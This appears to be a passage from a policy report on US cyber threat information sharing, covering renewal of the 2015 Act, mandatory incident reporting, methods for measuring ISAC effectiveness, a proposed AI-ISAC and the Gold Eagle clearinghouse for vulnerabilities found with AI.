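Some supporters would rather update the law first. Daniel favors a medium-term renewal of the current text, which would give Congress time to add new kinds of information, such as signs that someone is copying an AI model by training another model on its answers. He thinks the existing definitions arguably cover much of what companies need to share about AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that the definitions also do not explicitly mention the industrial equipment that attackers have been targeting. DHS and DOJ already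 treat information about such equipment as shareable, but their guidance is not legally binding, so a clearer definition would help water and electric utilities.

Others doubt the Act is worth keeping in its present form. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, summarized critics' complaints that the Act is too broad, intrudes on privacy and does little to reduce cyber risks. The privacy complaint has some basis, since a company has to remove only the irrelevant personal information it knows about. Recent inspector general reviews did not find that anyone had shared personal information in violation of the Act, but they focus on federal agencies, so they are weaker evidence about what companies send each other.

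The complaint about effectiveness is harder to answer, because after ten years of protected sharing there is little public evidence of how much it helps. This lack of evidence is a better reason to add a reporting requirement than to let the Act expire. Congress could renew the Act for ten years and ask DHS to publish, every two years, how many companies share and how often recipients use what they get.

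### Senator Paul's objection

The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He will support a long-term renewal only if Congress also adopts an amendment barring federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. He told Roll Call that the amendment would make it illegal to send the FBI to threaten Twitter or Facebook. He is also angry about CISA's efforts during the Biden administration to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that these efforts restricted free speech and said they had ended.

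Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Paul of confusing the law, often called "CISA 2015," with the agency, also known as CISA. Peters has introduced one bill that would extend the Act unchanged through fiscal 2035 and another that would also rename it the Protecting America from Cyber Threats Act. A House committee unanimously approved a separate renewal bill that would also rename the Act.

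The text of the Act supports Peters. It defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that the First Amendment does not protect and that could harm a computer system or the information on it. A false post about an election doesn't fit that definition, so the Act gives CISA no authority to share information about it. But Paul could accept this and still hold out, because many businesses want the law, which gives him leverage to pass something he cares about. His amendment may deserve its own vote, but it is a weak reason to remove protection from a bank that wants to share a hostile internet address.

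Paul's leverage will probably shrink soon. Democrats won the Senate in November 2026, so he will lose the chairmanship in January. Peters is retiring, but Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, the next most senior Democrat on the committee, cosponsored Peters's plain ten-year extension. The Act would still need another short renewal to avoid a lapse before January.

### Private meetings and the end of the advisory council

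The 2015 Act protects technical information, but companies and officials also need to discuss plans. When a federal agency asks a group of outsiders for joint advice, the Federal Advisory Committee Act usually requires public notice, open meetings and public records. If the Department of Energy asked several power companies to recommend which substations to guard first, discussing the weakest ones in public would help an attacker.

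DHS solved this problem in 2006 by creating the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council and exempting it from those rules. Sector coordinating councils could then meet privately with their federal counterparts. DHS abolished this framework in March 2025.

ISACs could continue most of their daily work without the council, because a center that tells CISA about an attack is passing on facts, not giving joint advice. But joint planning became riskier. During both lapses of the 2015 Act, companies had neither the Act's protections nor the council.

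In July 2026, DHS announced the replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reported that ANCHOR-CI has four types of councils and draws on lessons from its predecessor. It gives companies a formal place to meet officials again, although CISA must approve the councils.

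Jennifer Lyn Walker's warning that ANCHOR-CI lacks the old system's liability protections is most relevant to these planning discussions. While the 2015 Act is in force, it protects a utility that shares an indicator at a meeting, but probably not one that argues its own substation should have priority over a neighbor's. An exemption from open meeting rules would keep that discussion private but would not prevent someone from suing over it.

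### Compulsory incident reporting

Congress had meanwhile decided that voluntary reports did not give the government a clear enough picture of attacks. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the change to incidents such as the Colonial Pipeline attack. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which became law in March 2022, will require many companies to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

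These duties begin only after CISA issues a final rule. Its 2024 draft would cover organizations in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors if they are too large to count as small businesses, plus certain others regardless of size, such as many hospitals and communications providers. It would also cover water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, leaving out most of the small systems that worry WaterISAC. In Poireault's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026), an executive at the security company Kiteworks estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organizations in total.

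CISA missed its October 2025 legal deadline for the rule, then missed targets of May and September 2026. The White House began reviewing the final version on October 1, and Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported that it was still under review on November 10. One difficulty is that many companies already report incidents to other agencies. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

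The two laws have different purposes. Under the 2015 Act, a bank shares an indicator so that others can block an attack, and companies and the government can all share with one another. Under the 2022 law, the victim reports to the government after the damage has begun. Sending indicators to CISA's automated feed generally won't satisfy the reporting duty, because the feed does not accept the details that regulators want.

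The 2022 law also protects the reports it requires. Public records laws will not apply to them, and agencies generally cannot use them as evidence in enforcement actions, but a regulator can still investigate the attack itself. If a company fails to report, CISA can issue a subpoena, and the government can go to court to enforce it.

A center may report for a member, because the law names ISAOs, and therefore ISACs, among the third parties a company can use, along with law firms, insurers and others. The company remains responsible if the report is late. Reporting through a center could be valuable to a hospital with a small security staff, since the center may already be helping it understand the attack. But members could also become warier of the center if they start to see it as a route to the government. A center that offers the service would do well to keep these reports separate from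 its ordinary alerts and let each member decide whether to use the service.

Compulsory reporting could help or hurt voluntary sharing. Once a company has written a report for CISA, sending a shorter version to its center takes little extra work. But its lawyers may insist that it tell everyone else as little as possible while the government is asking questions. The electricity industry has the most relevant experience, because it already combines compulsory and voluntary reports. NERC could help settle the question by publishing how many voluntary reports E-ISAC received before and after compulsory reporting began.

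Congress could make some sharing under the 2015 Act compulsory too. The Congressional Research Service suggests that such a requirement might apply to infrastructure companies, or to cybersecurity firms and cloud providers that collect threat information from many customers. The second group is more promising, because a large cloud provider can see the same attack on hundreds of customers and has the staff to describe it, whereas a small utility may not notice the attack at all. But a provider could meet the requirement by sending thousands of low-quality indicators, so Congress would need to specify what makes a report useful.

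## Attempts to measure whether sharing works

Centers' software automatically counts the reports they handle, but it is much harder to find out whether those reports prevented any harm.

### Activity, reach, use and outcome

Anyone judging a center can count four things. The table illustrates each with the Ohio bank's warning about a hostile server.

| Measure | What to ask about the warning | How the answer can mislead |
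|---|---|---|
| Activity | How many reports and alerts did the center send? | A center can send more by lowering its standards |
| Reach | What share of the industry could receive them? | Staff may never open the alert |
| Use | How many banks blocked the server? | Another security tool may have blocked it already |
| Outcome | How many break-ins did the warning prevent? | Nobody can observe an attack that did not happen |

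Centers most readily publish the number of organizations they serve, as FS-ISAC, WaterISAC and MS-ISAC all do. Figures on whether members use the information are less common, though the New England group asked its members in a survey whether they had changed their defenses. FS-ISAC claimed that its work on the 2020 extortion campaign had produced results, but it gave no comparison to support the claim.

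### How much of an industry a center reaches

GAO collected reach figures from 15 ISACs for testimony to Congress in April 2004. It interviewed officials at each center with a structured set of questions, but did not check the numbers they gave. A selection:

| Center | Coverage it reported | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 200 members with 90% of the industry's assets | Dues, plus $2 million from the Treasury |
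| Electricity | More than 90% of NERC's members | NERC |
| Oil and gas | 85% of the industry | Department of Energy grants |
| Chemicals | 285 businesses, 90% of the industry | Trade association |
| Freight railroads | 95% of the industry | Dues and a federal grant |
| Trucking | Over 90% of the largest for-hire carriers | Trade association |
| Telecommunications | 95% of wireline and of wireless providers | Federal government |
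| Technology | 90% of desktop operating systems, 85% of routers | Founding members |
| Water | 275 to 300 utilities | Dues, plus $2 million from the EPA |
| State governments | 49 states and the District of Columbia | New York State |
| Food | More than 40 trade associations | None; volunteers ran it |

These percentages, most of them high, do not measure the same thing. The technology center counted its members' share of the market for their products. If a company that makes most of the world's routers joins, the center "covers" those routers, even though the businesses that own them may never hear from the center. The chemical center's figure is doubtful because its officials also told GAO that they had difficulty determining what percentage of the industry the center included.

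The banks' center, like WaterISAC, could report very different figures for its reach. Its members held 90% of the industry's assets but made up only 0.8% of the more than 25,000 financial firms. About 33% of firms received its most urgent alerts, mostly because trade associations forwarded them.

FS-ISAC aimed to get urgent alerts to 80% of firms by the end of 2004 and 99% by the end of 2005. It reported that its reach grew from 0.2% of firms in March 2003 to 30% a year later. Most of that increase must have come from counting firms that received forwarded alerts as well as those that joined. The forwarded alerts probably helped small banks, but they did not mean that 30% of firms were sharing anything. FS-ISAC also planned to ask regulators to add ISAC membership to their audit checklists. That would also have increased its reach, partly by attracting banks that joined only to satisfy examiners.

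Ten years later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, wanted carmakers to form a center and commissioned a study of the existing ones. *Assessment of the Information Sharing and Analysis Center Model* (McCarthy, Harnett and colleagues, 2014) described how the centers organized themselves and how a new one could save time by adapting their charters and membership agreements. Its figures for the centers' reach came from the National Council of ISACs. By then FS-ISAC could reach 99% of banks and credit unions through 30 associations, and WaterISAC sent information to utilities serving over 65% of Americans.

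Four of the technology center's figures were the same as in 2004: 90% of desktop operating systems, 85% of databases, 85% of routers and 65% of security software. The technology industry had changed a great deal since then, so somebody probably repeated the old figures instead of measuring again.

McCarthy and colleagues wrote that the success of ISACs is "best defined by their longevity in service" and by the appearance of new ones. They did not set out to test whether members suffered fewer attacks than other companies. Survival is some evidence of value when members choose to pay dues, but it is much weaker evidence when someone else pays. MS-ISAC's loss of members after its federal funding ended suggests as much. New centers are also a poor sign of success if their founders are copying an untested model.

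### What federal auditors asked for

The centers told GAO in 2004 that the government's warnings were too few, too vague and too slow. One center said that information from DHS arrived no earlier than news reports, which sometimes had more detail. Ten centers wanted federal money, partly to develop measures of their own performance. The National Council added that companies often struggle to see the benefits of sharing, while the costs and risks are direct and foreseeable. Poor measurement therefore worsens the reporting problem, because a security chief who cannot show that sharing helps will find it harder to persuade the company's lawyers to allow it.

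In July 2004 GAO recommended that DHS write a plan describing who was responsible for what, and set procedures for dealing with the ISACs and for passing information among its own offices. DHS generally agreed. GAO marked the first recommendation as implemented after the National Infrastructure Protection Plan appeared in 2006, and the second after DHS issued two policies in early 2007. Both recommendations called for documents, and neither required DHS to show that ISACs now received warnings before newspapers did.

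GAO returned to the subject in 2023, when it interviewed 14 federal agencies and seven other organizations, including E-ISAC and MS-ISAC. It asked open-ended questions about what made sharing harder and then counted the answers:

| Problem | Organizations that raised it (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Too little money or staff | 13 |
| Limits on sharing classified or sensitive information | 13 |
| Information arrives too late | 10 |
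| Companies share too little voluntarily | 9 |
| Recipients cannot act on the information | 9 |
| Weak relationships | 8 |

GAO reported that one organization outside the federal government said the FBI had briefed it about a threat about five months after the threat was identified. The counts show how many organizations mentioned a problem, not how serious it was, and two thirds of those asked were federal agencies, so the results are not directly comparable with the 2004 interviews. Still, ISACs had complained about late and vague warnings 19 years earlier, so the plan and the policies evidently did not solve the problem.

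This time GAO asked for evidence of results. The White House had published a cybersecurity plan with eight information-sharing initiatives, none of which had a measure of whether it worked. GAO recommended that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which wrote the plan, add outcome measures. It also asked CISA to assess whether the government was using the best mix of sharing methods and whether it should retire some. Agencies were using 11 methods, including ISACs.

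The cyber director's office agreed with the finding but not the recommendation. In another review, its staff told GAO that outcome measures were not realistic yet. GAO disagreed, saying that information the Treasury already collects could help measure efforts to disrupt ransomware. Officials could use the Treasury's data to tell whether ransomware is getting worse, but that depends on many things besides information sharing, such as the price of cryptocurrency and whether the police have arrested a major gang. A more direct measure would be the share of utilities that fixed a flaw within a week of a warning. It would measure use rather than outcomes, but officials could collect it and would know what to do if it fell.

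Neither recommendation has led to much. In December 2024 the cyber director's staff said they were working on outcome measures for the next version of the plan, and GAO left the recommendation open. CISA sent GAO documents about its efforts in November 2024 and September 2025, including agendas and notes from monthly classified briefings. These showed that the briefings took place, but GAO had asked whether such activity was worth continuing. It replied that CISA had not compared the briefings with the other methods.

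### The government's automated feed

CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing feed has unusually detailed public numbers because inspectors general have had to report on the 2015 Act every two years. CISA created the feed in 2016, and participation is free and voluntary. A participant's software sends CISA an indicator in a standard format. CISA's system checks it for personal information and passes anything doubtful to a human reviewer. CISA conceals who sent the indicator and attaches a score that helps recipients decide whether to trust it. The indicator then goes into one or more of three collections: one for federal agencies, one for all participants, and one for companies that have signed a further agreement. Recipients' security tools can download it automatically.

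DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the department's inspector general, gives these totals:

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

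Participation in the feed and the volume of data shared through it moved almost independently. In 2021 the feed lost half its participants, but volume fell by only 18%. The next year it lost a tenth of its participants and volume fell by 92%, mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing. The Record reported that the agency had unspecified security concerns. The same article cited an earlier audit that blamed the fall in participation partly on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping data contributors.

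The recovery in 2024 also came from a single company, a private cybersecurity platform that joined that March. It supplied 89% of the items in the collection for all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection, more than 4 million in each. The yearly total adds the collections together, so it probably counts many items twice. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

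The feed costs about $1 million a month to run. At that rate, the cost per item was about $11 in 2023 and just over $1 in 2024. Almost all of the drop came from one new contributor, and cost per item does not measure the items' quality, though an official could present the drop as a tenfold gain in efficiency.

The record year of 2020 shows why the feed should not be judged by volume. Participation and volume had both been rising, but DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made only limited progress in 2019 and 2020 in improving the quality of the information. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* quoted the auditors' conclusion that the information "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats."

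For the 2025 audit, DHS OIG asked 135 participants what they thought of the feed. Only ten replied, all private organizations, and they found it useful. Participants who had stopped paying attention to the feed were presumably less likely to answer. The auditors also examined 34 items, a very small sample of the 11 million from a two-year period, and judged that CISA had shared them promptly and adequately.

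Congress required the inspectors general to check agencies' policies, their handling of classified material, the barriers to sharing and how agencies used the information they received. It did not require them to estimate how many attacks the sharing prevented. IC OIG (2025), a joint report from the intelligence agencies' inspector general, combines the agencies' answers on whether they had complied. CISA officials told the auditors that CISA had used other agencies' information to reduce threats, but they did not give a number.

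In December 2023, CISA ended a service that had shared 2,315 classified indicators and defensive measures that year with a small number of infrastructure companies. It told DHS OIG that classified indicators had cost more in technology and staff "than any assumed successes warranted." The word "assumed" suggests that CISA had no firm count of them. CISA has also promised to weigh the costs and benefits of its automated feed, with a target date of June 2026, though it told Bloomberg Government (*Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses*, 2025) that it would keep the feed running even without the 2015 Act.

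### Why the feed is weak evidence about ISACs

The troubles of the government's feed do not show that ISACs are failing too. Participants told CISA that they could cope with the volume but had trouble picking out the indicators relevant to their own sector, and some preferred more specialized sources, which include ISACs. If a bank leaves the feed because FS-ISAC serves it better, the feed looks worse, but the bank may be just as safe as before.

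The participant count is also hard to interpret because an ISAC that passes the feed on to 5,000 members counts as one participant, the same as a company that uses the feed only for itself. The feed carries mostly machine-readable technical data, so its record doesn't cover the calls, exercises and personal contacts that ISAC members also pay for.

If one or two members supply most of an ISAC's reports, the center could suddenly lose most of its activity, as CISA's feed did in 2022. An ISAC could publish the share of reports that comes from its ten most active members without naming them.

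### A volunteer community that researchers could watch

Researchers got a closer look at sharing during the pandemic. In March 2020 Joshua Saxe, a specialist at the security company Sophos, started the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, in which volunteers and companies pooled information about pandemic-related scams and attacks. Anyone could join, and over 4,000 people and organizations did within three months. The coalition published a free list of malicious web domains for others to block.

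For *Helping hands* (2022), Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues joined the group openly as researchers. They collected the domains that members submitted to its main sharing platform, tracked which ones reached the published list, and checked when browsers, security companies and the firms that register domains acted against the listed ones.

Of the 738 members the platform admitted, only 47 submitted anything, and ten people made 90% of the submissions. Some of those who submitted nothing were probably free-riding, but many may have had nothing to report. Submissions were similarly concentrated in an earlier volunteer project that collects fraudulent websites, where the top ten contributors made about 70% of them.

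The coalition also accepted only about 5% of the domains that members submitted through the platform. To avoid blocking innocent websites, it checked each domain with VirusTotal, which combines the results of 84 automated scanners. It listed domains that ten or more scanners flagged as malicious and dropped those that fewer than four flagged. Volunteers were supposed to review the rest. These checks kept mistakes rare, and when the researchers visited 250 newly listed domains, they judged only three to be legitimate. But if ten scanners already flag a domain, many companies already have some protection against it, so the coalition was filtering out the new discoveries that were the best reason to have a community.

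Bouwman and colleagues then measured whether the list was ahead of existing defenses. Someone had already acted on 58.4% of the domains before they appeared on the list, compared with only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. The coalition was therefore ahead more often on its own subject, but its list had drifted toward ordinary fraud, and only 2.6% of the domains contained a word related to the pandemic.

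That difference gives some support to the idea behind ISACs, that a group with a narrow focus notices things general defenses miss. The support is limited because the coalition was a temporary, free and open group that ran on goodwill in an emergency, while an ISAC vets its members and can pay analysts. Detecting threats first also doesn't show that the list prevented harm. The coalition reported that over 60,000 internet addresses had downloaded it, but nobody knows how many attacks they blocked with it. An ISAC could most usefully copy the method, checking how many of its own indicators it had before commercial tools did, without asking members to reveal anything.

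### When members look safer for another reason

Comparing the breach rates of members and nonmembers, the obvious way to measure outcomes, can give a badly wrong result even if every number is correct.

In a hypothetical industry of 1,000 firms, half have strong security and a 4% chance of a breach each year, and half have weak security and a 12% chance. A new center opens, and 180 of the strong firms and 20 of the weak ones join. Its alerts do not change any firm's risk.

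| Group | Expected breaches | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 members (180 strong, 20 weak) | 7.2 + 2.4 = 9.6 | 4.8% |
| 800 others (320 strong, 480 weak) | 12.8 + 57.6 = 70.4 | 8.8% |

The center could truthfully announce that its members suffer breaches 45% less often than other firms, but the whole difference arises because strong firms make up 90% of members and only 40% of nonmembers. A strong firm has the same 4% risk whether or not it is a member. This selection effect is likely at real centers, because a firm with a good security team is more likely to want alerts and to have someone who can read them.

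Selection can also make a center look worse than it is. If firms tend to join because they have been attacked or expect to be, the members might be 20 firms with strong security and 180 with weak security. If the alerts were useless, members' breach rate would be 11.2%, against 7.2% for everyone else. Alerts that prevented a quarter of members' breaches would lower their rate to 8.4%, which is still higher than that of nonmembers, so the center would look harmful even though it was very effective.

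Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing firms of the same size and type. Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* to study how companies change their defenses after an attack. They combined public reports of ransomware attacks with several years of data on the security products that companies use, and compared attacked firms with similar firms that were not attacked. A researcher with an ISAC's membership list could use much the same method to study whether joining helps, but it would still miss differences that the data do not record, such as whether the chief executive takes security seriously.

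### Attacks that nobody sees, or only members see

Even with a perfect comparison group, the center would have to decide what to count. When the Oregon bank's firewall blocks the hostile address, it records a failed connection. That connection might have led to an expensive theft, or another tool might have stopped it a second later. The center will greatly exaggerate its success if it counts every blocked connection as a prevented attack, but it will miss most of the benefit if it counts only cases in which a member can prove that the alert made the difference.

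Members may also get better at noticing attacks, which makes them look less safe. Suppose that without a center, a group of 1,000 members and a group of 1,000 similar nonmembers would each suffer 100 intrusions a year in total. The center prevents 30 of the members' intrusions and teaches members what to look for, so they notice 80% of the remaining 70, or 56. The nonmembers notice half of their 100, or 50. Someone comparing the reported figures would conclude that membership leads to more intrusions, although it prevented 30% of them.

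Serious breaches are also fairly rare, so a small center with, say, 300 members cannot learn much from a year's results. If membership cuts the yearly risk of a serious breach from 8% to 6%, a standard statistical test needs about 2,550 members and as many nonmembers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year.

Confidentiality makes it hard for outside researchers to measure whether sharing works, and centers have no general duty to report results. No one promised to publish even the measures that the Treasury required of FS-ISAC in 2003. When publication is optional, a center can release only its flattering figures, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has done so.

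### Studies that could work

The best way to deal with selection bias is to choose at random who joins first. A center that plans to offer free membership to 2,000 small towns probably cannot enroll them all in one month. It could draw lots, enroll half in January and the other half a year later, and compare the two groups in the meantime. Both groups would have roughly the same mix of towns with strong and weak security. If Congress makes MS-ISAC membership free again, the center will have a good opportunity to run such a trial.

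Researchers can compare enrolled and unenrolled towns by scanning the internet for equipment with a known flaw. Scans are better than towns' own reports because members may notice more attacks than nonmembers do, and scans work whether or not a town has any security staff. After the center warns its members about the flaw, the researchers would count how many affected towns in each group still have it a month later. This measures whether towns use the warnings rather than whether they suffer fewer attacks, but it needs far fewer towns than a comparison of attacks would. If 40% of the unenrolled towns and 30% of the enrolled ones remain exposed, about 360 affected towns in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

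A staggered study would probably understate the benefit somewhat, because enrolled towns may pass warnings to neighbors still waiting to enroll. The center should send urgent warnings to every town, because an experiment doesn't justify leaving a town's pumps exposed. The study can rely on less urgent alerts.

Established centers cannot easily go back and assign organizations to groups at random, but they could measure how quickly members and nonmembers block the same threat. A security company with customers in both groups would have the records. Members may be faster even without warnings, so the company would also need to look at threats the center never mentioned. Suppose members typically take 20 hours to block those threats and nonmembers take 30, while for threats the center warned about, members take 8 hours and nonmembers take 28. The members' lead grows from 10 hours to 20, so the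 warnings probably saved them about 10 hours. This estimate would be too high if the center tends to warn about threats that are easy to block, so researchers should compare threats of the same kind.

Centers could also run small experiments on their own alerts. A center might send half its members the usual technical description and the other half a version that begins with one plain instruction, then see which group blocks the address in the alert sooner. Every member would still get the warning, and the results would help the center improve, though they would not show whether the center is worth its dues.

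CISA's planned reporting rule might eventually help measure outcomes. If the final rule covers hundreds of thousands of organizations, CISA could ask each one that reports an attack whether it belongs to an ISAC, and publish only the totals. Members and nonmembers would then report attacks under the same legal definition. Differences in which organizations join and how well they detect attacks would still distort the comparison, so the totals would be most useful alongside a staggered study.

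None of these studies requires a center to publish a member's secrets. The expense is also modest for larger centers, because much of the work is keeping dates and counts that their software already records. The greater deterrent is probably the chance of disappointing results. A center that depends on dues or grants risks its funding when it tests itself, especially if its rivals for the same money do not. Funders could reduce that risk by asking every center they support for the same few measures, and by giving a center with a poor first result a chance to change its alerts before they cut its budget.

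## Artificial intelligence: a proposed center and a federal clearinghouse

In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed an ISAC for artificial intelligence, but as of December 2026 there was no public sign that it had opened. Meanwhile, the government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that people find with AI. A White House task force also began designing a system for AI developers to report security breaches and other incidents. These plans depend on voluntary cooperation, as most ISACs do, but a few rival developers hold much of the information.

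### A center for a technology

In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the administration told DHS to set up the AI-ISAC with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the plan, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, the center would promote the sharing of "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure.

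Cybersecurity Dive expected the proposed AI center to deal with two kinds of threat. Criminals may use AI to write convincing fraudulent emails or malicious software that acts on its own, in which case banks and utilities need the warning. Attackers may also exploit a weakness in an AI model, and the companies that build and run the model would need to know first.

Industries have usually built or chosen their own ISACs, even with government encouragement, but DHS would establish the proposed AI center. It would also be the first ISAC devoted to a technology rather than a sector. AI has no lead agency and no sector coordinating council that could recognize a center on the industry's behalf. A federal organization has led an ISAC before, managing the one for telecommunications from 2000, but that center's members had already worked together for 16 years by then.

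On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, then a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo was circulating among agencies with "a couple of different options" and no timeline. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had and to balance government and industry leadership. He also hoped to design the center well enough that industry would not later build "a separate, parallel group."

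Taking time over that balance is reasonable, because whoever runs the center will decide who reads the reports. Meanwhile, eight communications companies announced their own ISAC in May, partly to fight AI-powered attacks, and software companies started several programs to coordinate the repair of flaws.

### Whether AI needs its own center

IT-ISAC, the technology industry's center, thinks the government should use existing ISACs. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* describes AI as one of many tools that attackers use and points out that no one has founded an ISAC for phishing or custom malware. An ISAC is supposed to assess all the threats its members face and tell them which matter most. A hospital and a power company may also need different advice about the same AI-powered attack, and their own ISACs know their equipment.

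IT-ISAC added that nothing prevents the government from sharing what it knows about AI threats now. IT-ISAC already has forums on the subject, and ISACs exchange such information through their National Council. Government channels also existed, and in January 2025 CISA (2025) published a playbook of voluntary procedures for sharing AI security information with companies and foreign partners.

IT-ISAC has a stake in the answer because a new center might compete with it for members and attention, but its argument is convincing for attacks on ordinary companies. If an AI program breaks into a bank through a stolen password, other banks need to know about the password and the hostile server, and FS-ISAC can already tell them.

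The argument is weaker for dangers outside computer security. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman 2026) calls for an AI "threat fusion center" because future models may help people develop biological weapons. Hersman notes that cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable, and that companies and officials have channels for discussing them. She argues that no such channel exists for biological misuse, and that much of the relevant intelligence is highly classified. A developer may therefore not know which requests to its model are cause for concern, and officials may not know what the model can do.

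Hersman's example of the consequences is a dispute over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models. On June 12, 2026, the government forced the company to withdraw both models over security concerns. Anthropic disputed the decision and restored access after reaching an agreement with the government at the end of the month. Hersman blames the dispute on the lack of a shared factual basis and standard procedures. An established center might have given the two sides a place to compare evidence, though it would not have settled how much risk was acceptable.

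The most useful new body would therefore probably be small, with developers and officials who have security clearances. It would not need to send more alerts to every water utility. Developers could discuss ordinary cyber threats in a group inside IT-ISAC, as food companies did for years. However, IT-ISAC could not arrange access to classified biological intelligence by itself, so the government would have to help whichever organization hosted the group.

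### How Gold Eagle began

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. In section 2(d) he told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the national cyber director, DHS and the Defense Department. The agencies were to work with AI companies and infrastructure operators "in voluntary collaboration."

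They announced Gold Eagle on July 14, twelve days late but only six weeks after the order. By then the AI-ISAC had been under discussion for almost a year. The government could move faster on Gold Eagle partly because it started with its own agencies and an existing reporting platform, and did not first have to agree with an industry on who would govern the result.

The Treasury houses the clearinghouse, and CISA and the Defense Department help run it. Choosing the Treasury is unusual because Congress gave CISA the job of coordinating civilian cyber defense. One reason for the choice may be that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos to look for flaws.

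While ISACs mostly warn about attacks, Gold Eagle is supposed to find weaknesses before anyone uses them, and to get them fixed.

### From a reported flaw to a patch

Suppose a researcher uses an AI model to search for flaws in a free software library that many pump controllers contain, and finds one that would let an outsider stop the pumps. Thousands of people may be running similar searches, so the library's volunteer maintainers could receive the same report many times, along with incorrect ones.

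Accounts differ on where the researcher's report should go first. Cybersecurity Dive described the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs, as the core of Gold Eagle and open to reports from anyone. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes Gold Eagle as a separate platform that collects AI-generated reports and passes selected ones to VINCE. The second account fits better with CISA's advice that people with traditional reports should "continue to use VINCE," quoted in the law firm Wiley's alert *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

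However the report arrives, software removes duplicates and helps check that the flaw is real. A team of government and industry engineers then decides how urgent the flaw is and works on a fix, as a White House official explained in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Coordinators can use VINCE to contact the maintainers privately, so that the maintainers can prepare a patch before attackers learn of the flaw.

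The clearinghouse must then get the patch to the people who need it. At the launch, officials were still building a way to tell companies about flaws without leaking them. The makers of the pump controllers would also have to add the corrected library to their products, and each water utility would have to install the update. These last steps are voluntary because Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw.

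CISA has since scheduled a new platform, VINCE-NT, for September 17 and required its use for all reports to CISA after November 17, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. Researchers can still send reports to the university's coordinators through the old VINCE, but they should not expect CISA to act on them. It is unclear which platform Gold Eagle now feeds.

### What a company risks by taking part

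No company has to report flaws to Gold Eagle, and joining does not require a license. But by the end of July the administration had not published rules on who could see submissions, how it would protect the confidential details in them, or whether regulators could use those details.

The 2015 Act treats a software flaw as an indicator, so its protections may apply, but K&L Gates warned companies not to assume they do. A report to a university's platform may not count as sharing with the federal government, or as using the DHS route that the liability shield normally requires. A White House official said Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Act, whose current extension ends on December 11.

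Some software makers may trust the university's institute more than they would a commercial rival. It is a federally funded research center, so it must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private businesses. But the institute owes full disclosure of its affairs to its sponsor, the Defense Department, so a company may want to know whether the department would learn of a flaw before it is patched.

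Independent researchers have weaker protection than companies. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors to decline hacking charges for good-faith security research. A later administration could withdraw that policy, and it does not prevent a software company from suing a researcher.

### Experts' doubts about Gold Eagle

Officials want to keep different teams from duplicating work on the same software. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that this "only works on the people inside the tent." A simple calculation supports her. Suppose ten teams can each scan 100 of 1,000 important programs. If each team chooses at random, they will cover about 651 on average, because their choices will overlap. If a clearinghouse coordinates all ten, they can cover all 1,000. But if it coordinates only five and the others still choose at random,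 average coverage rises to only about 705.

The calculation somewhat exaggerates the waste, because two models may find different flaws in the same program. Still, half the teams produce less than a sixth of the possible gain. Moussouris thought a more realistic goal was to keep federal agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, doubted that checking reports would help much either, because companies have become better at separating real flaws from AI's mistakes. He saw more value in the government telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Unlike most volunteer maintainers, officials may know which industries foreign hackers are targeting. Faster patching would also help. The security company Mandiant said in March that patches arrived an average of seven days after attackers could exploit the flaws.

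Capacity is a more serious problem. Moussouris said the university's coordination center could not afford enough analysts. AI can speed up sorting, but people still have to negotiate with software makers and judge whether a patch might shut down a factory. Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, called in August for "ruthless prioritization," which amounts to accepting that many flaws will have to wait.

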